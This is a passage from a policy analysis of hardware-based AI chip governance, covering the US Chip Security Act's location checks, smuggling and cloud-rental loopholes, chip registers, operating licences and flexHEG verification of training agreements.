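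The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the main US export-control law and carry the same penalties. The Secretary could waive the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing powers can't deal with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

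The deadlines have roughly doubled since the first version, as Rehman's comparison shows.

| Step | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Rule on reporting missed checks | 180 days | One year, and the duty is optional |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if suitable | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

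If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the department would have to send Congress a first report by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The first mechanisms would be due at the end of 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, thinks this is far too slow and wants the department to treat the deadlines as upper limits. That is sensible for software checks, which have already been demonstrated. Rules for inspections and company statements may need more of the allowed time, because officials have to decide whom to trust to carry out the inspections and make the statements.

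### From separate bill to defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version on 15 May, according to the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification on advanced chips.

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In the summer, supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

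Lawmakers paired the Chip Security Act with two other measures. Senator Jim Banks had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Unlike these sales restrictions, the Chip Security Act concerns what happens to chips after a sale.

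Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the final approval needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defense bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of three measures in the text on chip exports to China. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote that week, and attributed the measures' momentum partly to revelations about Huang's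 relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. On 9 December the bill still needed final votes in both chambers and the President's signature.

### Is it feasible?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked Congress to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first and warned that the measures could cost too much without achieving their goals. Other critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

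The argument about design time is now much weaker, because the June text doesn't require new hardware and recent NVIDIA chips already contain the signing key that a timed check needs. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that NVIDIA had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. An account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's decision to build Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service that Huang told senators helps detect and prevent smuggling.

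The industry's point about achieving the goals is stronger. A few engineers can get an H100 that hasn't been tampered with to respond to a landmark server, but that doesn't show the system will catch a smuggler with a large budget. The bill gives the industry some of the review it wanted. Before the first rules take effect, the Commerce Department has to consult companies, estimate costs and recommend feasible, cost-effective mechanisms. In later assessments, it must also estimate what it would cost a smuggler to defeat the mechanisms at scale, which is a better test than a demonstration.

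The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten more staff at BIS and $12 million through 2031. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It doesn't list landmark servers or a corps of inspectors, which implies that somebody else would pay for most of the checking.

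### Backdoors and foreign trust

Chinese authorities questioned NVIDIA about the security of its chips in 2025, while the bill was still pending. NVIDIA answered that its GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. The company worries that foreign customers won't distinguish a chip that reports its location from one that a foreign government can control.

The two are technically quite different, because the landmark server in a timed check doesn't need the ability to read the chip's memory, change its settings or stop its work. New firmware could still introduce a flaw, and the June text requires the department's later assessments to examine that risk. The department should prefer a small program that only answers challenges, because it would be easier to review than a general monitoring agent that collects dozens of measurements.

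It is harder to dismiss the commercial risk that governments will see American chips as surveillance devices and buy from Huawei, even when its chips are worse. In 2025, Transformer judged Huawei far behind in quality and scale, which limits how many customers could switch soon. The bill could also benefit buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, because it requires the department to consider looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. A data centre that could prove where its chips were might then get larger shipments with less paperwork.

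A lawful buyer in China has much less to gain. Washington still allows sales of H200s to China case by case, and under the June text those chips would need a mechanism too. Asking a Chinese company to admit American auditors or respond to an American-approved server would probably revive the 2025 dispute. Beijing has already denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The department could use its power to vary mechanisms by region for lawful sales in China, since the only diversion risk for a chip licensed for China is that it reaches a forbidden user.

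### Privacy

A timed reply reveals roughly how far a chip is from a landmark, but not the data on the chip or the model its owner is training. An on-site audit reveals much more, including the building's layout and the customer's equipment.

The larger privacy problem is the government's record of every exported chip. Someone who obtained it could see how much computing power each company and country has, and where to find it. Foreign intelligence services and thieves would want that list. Under the June text, the department should allow for other countries' data laws, but officials have to prioritise confidentiality only when developing the later, stronger mechanisms. That priority should apply from the start, because the department may begin compiling the record years before those mechanisms exist.

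### Chips that go offline

A smuggler can defeat a timed check by never connecting the chips to a landmark. The law wouldn't disable chips that don't respond, so the buyer in China can train models on them as usual.

Supporters' best reply is that a missing location signal can also alert officials. The reporting rule that the March text required covers any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, so a chip that stops sending its location from Kuala Lumpur would attract attention even if it never sent one from Shenzhen. This works only if officials know which chips should be sending their locations and the final rule includes the duty to report. The change from "includes" to "may include" therefore matters more than any of the technical details.

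A missing response to a location check also comes too late to save chips that are already gone, so it is mainly useful for protecting the next shipment. Suppose a new distributor orders 12,000 GPUs in monthly batches of 1,000. If the seller ships every batch on schedule and an inspector arrives after a year, all 12,000 could be missing. If the seller releases each batch only after location checks confirm that the previous one is at the approved site, a thief who never installs the chips gets 1,000. This rule would delay honest buyers whose buildings weren't ready, so sellers could relax it for customers with a good record.

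A more patient smuggler could install each batch, let it respond to a location check, and move it later. Regular checks would reveal the move within days or weeks, but the distributor might have received several more batches by then.

### Renting what one cannot buy

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one, and send its data and programs there over the internet. The chip will pass every location check because it is in Malaysia.

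Distance does little to prevent this, because training takes weeks, while a cluster's outside connections can bring the data in and send the finished weights out in well under an hour.

Epoch AI notes that such rental is generally legal under current US rules, subject to restrictions on particular uses and customers, and it excludes rented chips from its smuggling estimate. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, to address the gap. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

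Voluntary reporting will catch little if the cloud company is complicit. A stronger rule would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips, including whoever ultimately owns or pays for the account. Location checks would still help, because they would show which company had the chips and therefore whose customer records to examine. Without a customer identification rule, better location checks could move demand from smuggled chips to rented ones. The United States would still gain from that shift, because it can cut off a rental but can't recover a chip that has been smuggled into China.

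### Who should run the checks

The June text leaves the Commerce Department to decide who has to report what. CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own form of location verification at first. After a test period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

CSET thinks a single body should be responsible for reporting. That body, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, would know where each chip is supposed to be and verify its location even if the chip changed hands several times. The alternative is to make each new owner responsible in turn, but a shell company that dissolves after the sale can't report anything.

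CSET also wants a third party, certified by BIS, to operate the landmark and reporting servers, because a company with a stake in the result would have a conflict of interest. NVIDIA's history with Megaspeed illustrates the problem, since NVIDIA would have to report missing shipments while hoping to make further sales. Its chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and acknowledged smuggling only after much of it had become public. NVIDIA eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed, but an outside operator would have had no revenue to lose by acting earlier.

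The work is probably best divided by having NVIDIA supply the firmware and the list of chip identities, the outside operator run the servers, and BIS receive the alarms and decide what to do. NVIDIA would also have to report every sale to the operator, and buyers would have to report every resale, or the operator would check chips against the wrong address. Even a certified operator could make mistakes or take bribes, so BIS should place a few of its own chips at secret locations and test whether the operator reports them correctly.

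### What a missed check justifies

Some legally held chips will fail checks because networks break and GPUs wear out. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock. If a register of 100,000 chips had the same share, and the smuggled chips never responded, 3,000 smuggled chips would miss every check. If 1% of the other chips also missed a check on a given day, that would add 970 chips. About one in four of the chips that failed to respond would then be where it should be.

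Waiting improves these odds. If owners repair most faults within a month and only 0.1% of lawfully held chips stay silent that long, 97 of them remain, or about 3% of all silent chips. Silence is then good enough evidence for an inspection but still a poor basis for a fine, since fining every silent chip's owner would punish the owners of 97 broken or stored GPUs.

The pattern across a buyer's chips is more informative than any single chip. Ten GPUs that don't report their location are probably faulty if they are spread over ten customers, but five hundred that all went to one new distributor suggest either a theft or a delay in constructing the building meant to house them. A visit can quickly show which it is.

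| What the checks show | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One chip misses a check or answers slowly | Retry, and give the owner time to repair it |
| Many of one buyer's chips stay silent for weeks | Inspect at short notice, and hold further shipments until the visit |
| The buyer refuses the visit, or can't produce the chips | Stop sales to the buyer and its related companies, and investigate |
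| Evidence shows who moved the chips or faked the replies | Fines or prosecution |

Inspectors should give little warning. Rehman points out that the word "periodic" in the bill would permit visits on a fixed schedule, which would let a dishonest buyer prepare. They should also have a sample of chips sign a fresh challenge, to rule out replicas.

Officials need less proof to stop sales than to impose a penalty. The Congressional Budget Office notes that applications to export these chips carry no presumption of approval, so BIS can refuse a buyer's next licence without proving that the buyer is a smuggler. A refusal could cost an honest buyer money, so BIS should set a deadline for the inspection and lift the hold if the chips are where they should be.

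Penalizing someone for diverting a chip requires evidence of what people did. A missing chip might have been stolen from an honest owner, and a slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved. Shipping records, payments, messages and the serial numbers of chips recovered in China can show who arranged a diversion. A fast reply from a chip could also be strong evidence. If a chip returned a valid signature to a landmark in Hong Kong within one millisecond, and nobody had extracted its key, it would have to be within 100 km of the landmark, or within 150 km if the signals travelled by radio. Few smugglers would let a chip answer that landmark, so prosecutors will seldom have such a measurement.

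## Registers, operating licences and checks on agreements

Identity checks could also help governments enforce rules on who owns AI chips, when they may run and what they may compute. A register of owners could use the keys that chips already have. Reliably switching off unlicensed chips, or proving how a company trained a model, would need hardware that chip makers have not built yet.

### A register of chips and owners

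An organisation's own register lists the machines the organisation trusts with its data, whereas a public register would list every advanced AI chip, whoever owned it, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. Each entry would need to give the chip's model, a hash of its public device identity key, its owner, operator and site, and its status (in use, in storage, under repair or destroyed).

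The key can confirm only that a chip matches its entry in the register. A chip held by a shell company produces the same response to a challenge as one held by a university. Ownership is a legal fact, so it has to be established from contracts and company records.

When one company sells GPU 137 to another, the register should challenge the chip before it leaves the seller and again after the buyer installs it. Both companies sign the transfer, and the seller stays responsible for the chip, even if it disappears in transit, until the second challenge succeeds. Suppose owners resell 10% of 100,000 chips each year and recording a sale takes 30 days. The register then lists the wrong owner for about 820 chips at any time. Shortening the delay to three days reduces that to about 82.

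Repairs are harder to record because a broken chip may not be able to sign anything, so an owner could report a working chip as dead and sell it. A chip should stay on the register until the manufacturer has received it or an inspector has seen it destroyed. Its replacement should get its own entry.

Response times can reveal that two devices are using the same copied key. Suppose a device using the key answers a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, and ten minutes later a device using the same key answers a server in Frankfurt equally fast. No single chip could have given both answers, because it could not have travelled that far in ten minutes. Without the response times, the second answer could have been relayed from the first chip.

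A register makes it possible to calculate how many chips are missing. Suppose a manufacturer has issued certificates for 100,000 chips. In one month, 93,000 answer a challenge, inspectors find 4,000 in storage or repair, and the register has proof that 1,500 were destroyed. The remaining 1,500 are missing. This calculation doesn't count chips that the manufacturer leaves out of the register, so countries that distrust one another would also want monitors in the factories.

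*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates a chip register as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One reason is that fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, so there are few places unrecorded chips could come from.

NVIDIA may soon have part of such a register. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service. But the service doesn't attest Hopper chips, the requirement doesn't cover every kind of buyer, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, would hold the records.

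### Operating licences

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip must renew to keep working at full speed. The chip sends an authority its identity *i* and a nonce *n*. The authority looks the chip up in the register and, if it finds no problem, returns

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *i* ‖ *n* ‖ *a*),

where *sk* is the authority's private key and *a* is an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and sets a counter to *a*. The counter falls as the chip works, and at zero the chip slows down or stops. Including *i* prevents the owner from using the licence on another chip, and including *n* prevents the owner from using it twice. Because the counter measures work, the owner can't extend the licence by slowing a clock.

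The chip needs permission to run because an order to stop wouldn't be reliable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the order.

RAND, a US research organisation, described a version called offline licensing in January 2024. A GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features in a similar way. Ansari also describes a tougher design by James Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of the chip. Using 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough for defences against voltage glitches and power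 analysis.

Existing chips might support a weaker form of operating licence. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest new firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The manufacturer would have to sign this firmware, and owners would have to install it. Someone with physical access to a chip could make it accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the signature, unless the chip is protected against this attack.

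In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, planned rules that would stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act doesn't direct officials to require this. In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip couldn't connect until its licence had been verified.

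If a check applies only when a chip joins a network, a smuggler could still run the chip on an isolated cluster, but a chip that won't start without a licence would be useless even there. NVIDIA has opposed such controls, and in 2025 it called kill switches "permanent flaws" and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

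NVIDIA's warning covers two dangers. An attacker could steal the authority's signing key and license smuggled chips, or block the authority's servers and stop lawful chips, including those in hospitals. An ordinary fault at the authority would have the same effect as blocking its servers. If the example cluster's 512 GPUs had 30-day licences with evenly spaced expiry dates, each renewed only at the last moment, a licence would expire every 84 minutes. An outage longer than that would stop any job that needed every GPU.

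Early renewal helps a great deal. The table assumes that the chips run at full speed and that each renewal resets the allowance.

| Licence lasts | Chip renews | Shortest outage that could stop a chip | Longest a chip works after its last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

Even a 90-day licence would greatly reduce the value of a smuggled chip, which could otherwise run for years, so there is little reason to accept the risks of a very short licence.

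Abuse is harder to prevent, because a government that can refuse licences to smugglers can also refuse them to political opponents. The flexHEG proposal suggests requiring signatures from several governments. If all five of five governments must sign, any one of them can shut down a chip. If one signature is enough, a single corrupt office can license a smuggler. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise, since three would have to refuse to stop a chip. It also means that server outages block fewer renewals. If each government's server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a chip that needs all five signatures can't renew 4.9% of the time, compared with about 0.001% for a chip that needs three.

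The proposal would also let a chip without a licence do small or pre-approved jobs, so a hospital could keep running an approved diagnostic model during a dispute. But if this permanent exception had a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

### What 512 genuine chips are computing

Governments might also want to check a promise about training, such as a limit on the size of new models. Attestation and landmark checks don't show which job the chips are running. If the example cluster's 512 GPUs all pass attestation and answer a landmark in the same room, they could still be simulating the weather or training a model to design viruses. Both jobs use the same firmware, so the measurements match the same reference values, and the keys and reply times don't depend on the job either.

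A confidential virtual machine can add a measurement of the program, which the data owner uses to recognise an approved job. This works because the owner has read the program and chosen its data. A foreign inspector would need the same access to a rival's most valuable secrets, and few companies or governments would allow it.

Identity does supply an upper limit on what a cluster could have done. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. To reach that total, 512 H100s would need

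10²⁵ / (512 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 9.8 million seconds,

or 113 days at full speed. If the cluster has existed for only 60 days, it can't have trained such a model by itself.

The developer could still spread the work over several clusters. Ansari cites an analysis that divides the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an older language model, into 58 pieces of 10²² each. The pieces don't have to run in one building, since startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A register might show that 58 apparently separate customers have the same owner, but only if it records who rents chips as well as who owns them.

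### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a chip's owner prove facts about the chip's work without revealing the details. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose processor whose design anyone can inspect.

Petrie and Aarne's most secure version uses an interlock, which puts the guarantee processor directly on the accelerator's data path, where it can record or block data as it passes. The verifier then doesn't have to rely on data the accelerator reports about its own work. They think replacing the network card is a promising way to do this, since an outside company might manage it without redesigning the GPU.

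The enclosure protects the evidence. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger erasure of the keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. For checking past work, tampering only needs to leave traces that an inspector can find later. A promise about future work requires erasing the keys or disabling the chip, because otherwise the owner could break open the enclosure and keep using the chip.

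The guarantee processors issue a signed receipt for each piece of work. Suppose each of the 512 GPUs contributes 10²¹ operations to one model. The processors add these up to get 5.12 × 10²³, and the developer shows the inspector only a signed statement that the total is below 10²⁴. Receipts can also contain hashes of the training data, so an auditor can confirm that the developer used a particular dataset.

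Proving that a cluster was not used for something requires accounting for all of its available time. In 30 days, 512 GPUs provide 15,360 GPU-days. If the receipts cover 14,900 GPU-days of work and idleness, the missing 460 would be enough for almost a full day of undisclosed training on the whole cluster.

Parties chosen in advance, which could be the chip's owner or a majority of several governments, can change the rules by signing firmware updates. Under the proposal, a chip might stop working unless it installs an update about every three months. That would make the update system an operating licence too, with the same risks of outages and abuse. A version that only verifies claims would avoid this.

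Some promises can't be turned into rules that a chip can check. A program that searches for software flaws looks the same whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also get around a limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them as parts of a larger system, because each guarantee processor would check only a model below the limit. Once a readable copy of a model leaves the protected chips, its owner can train it further elsewhere.

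A different method relies more on inspectors. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches on a computer that both sides trust. If a developer has falsified 1% of 10,000 stretches, repeating 300 of them catches at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

for about 3% of the original computation. But this tests only the training run that the developer has declared. To rule out a second, secret run, the inspectors still need the register and an account of what every chip was doing.

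Speed of detection matters because a country that breaks an agreement unnoticed could gain a decisive lead. According to the flexHEG proposal, an agreement could be stable if cheating gives at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is not much more than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A simple calculation, which counts defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing, gives cheating an expected value of

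0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

times that of keeping the agreement, which is close to break-even. If slow detection raised the chance of winning to 90%, the value would rise to about 1.2, and cheating would pay. These inputs are guesses, but they show why regular checks for missing chips could help even if inspectors never learn what those chips compute.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's study, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative.

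| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | No technical obstacle, but labour-intensive |
| Chip register | Near-term | Few factories to cover; physical fingerprints need more research |
| Licence checks | Near-term on existing security features; R&D against states | Existing features don't protect the GPU itself from physical attack |
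| Hardware off-switch | R&D | New chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones |
| Remote disablement | R&D technically; speculative politically | Other countries would object to the loss of control |
| FlexHEG claims | R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Proof of training by repeating parts of it | R&D | Nobody has shown that the methods are secure and efficient enough |
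| Joint approval of training by several parties | Speculative | No prototype; unclear who would hold the keys |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and part of that work is out of date. Ansari puts attestation of training jobs in the R&D group mainly because GPU confidential computing didn't support jobs on several GPUs. NVIDIA now lists eight-GPU configurations and describes a protected rack of 72 GPUs. That removes part of the objection, although large training runs still span many racks.

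The low ratings for flexHEG and hardware off-switches are more convincing, because as of April nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attack. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. RAND's 2024 report also called for more research into whether such mechanisms can stay secure in an adversary's hands.

Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. Ansari points out that even a state with a specialised laboratory would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, and that inspectors could look for traces of the attempt. A flaw secretly added at the factory is a greater danger because it would affect every chip at once.

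### Hazardous data on registered machines

A government could also require people to use hazardous data only on registered machines. The rule might apply to data at the most dangerous levels in the proposals on pathogen data. Each dataset would stay encrypted, and a key server would release the decryption keys only to machines in the public register.

This works well in a laboratory that follows the rule. An inspector can compare the key server's log with the register and challenge the machines directly. The laboratory can build most of this today with attestation and key release, though it still needs controls on its researchers and on the finished model.

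A dishonest laboratory can copy the data before encrypting it. The measurements first appear in readable form, on an instrument or an ordinary computer, and 40 terabytes fit on two large hard drives. The laboratory can then encrypt the official copy, train on registered machines and pass every check, while a second team uses the drives on an unregistered server. FlexHEG receipts would show that the official run used the approved data, but they contain no information about the other server.

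Results would be harder to copy if instruments encrypted them immediately. But the laboratory would still have its samples and could repeat the experiment on another instrument. Detecting this would require inspecting the laboratory, checking purchase records and protecting employees who report it.

The rule does even less about a group that gets the same data elsewhere, whether from a public database, a foreign collaborator or its own experiments. The group never needs a key from the official server, so its chips are never checked. It also doesn't need a large cluster. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. If the original training used 512 GPUs for 30 days, 1% of that is about 154 GPU-days, or about 19 days on one eight-GPU server.

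The group could evade a chip-level check for dangerous data. A guarantee processor could compare each file's hash with a list of forbidden hashes, but changing a single letter of a genome changes the hash. The group could also replace the genome's four letters with arbitrary numbers before training, and the chip would have no obvious way to recognise the data as a virus genome.

A rule restricting sensitive data to registered machines is worth having for new data that only a few known laboratories hold, provided that encryption starts as close to the instrument as possible. It would add little for data that is already public. The rule would also simplify prosecution, because a readable copy on an unregistered machine would itself be a violation, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the machine's owner intended.

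### Older chips and concentrated power

Requiring built-in checks in new chips would leave a large stock of older chips without them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours built-in checks but identifies this older hardware as a problem for the transition. A government can require owners to register their H100s, but it can't add a tamper-resistant counter to chips already made. A firmware update could add a weaker licence check, but smugglers would have no reason to install it.

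Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to design flexHEG into new chips and for those chips to displace the older ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Separate devices attached to existing chips could be ready sooner, but an attacker could detach them more easily. The older chips could also still be used to fine-tune a biological model long after they had become too slow for the largest training runs.

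The other concern is who would control the register and the licences. Gomes cites figures that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Most other countries would have to ask a foreign authority for permission to keep using machines they had bought. The nuclear comparison is weaker here, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but can't shut down a power station remotely.

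The flexHEG proposal argues that a version without enforcement would give states no new coercive power. That seems too optimistic, because a register and a set of receipts would make surveillance much easier, even if the chips never blocked a job. An international body could hold the register and show each government only the entries it needs, but its members would still have to agree on who could see the rest.

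Countries that dislike the terms can also look for other suppliers. Gomes warns that restrictions without an acceptable alternative push users towards smuggled hardware and unmonitored services. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up a rival's own chip industry. If that happened, the new chips would not carry NVIDIA's keys or any licence checks.
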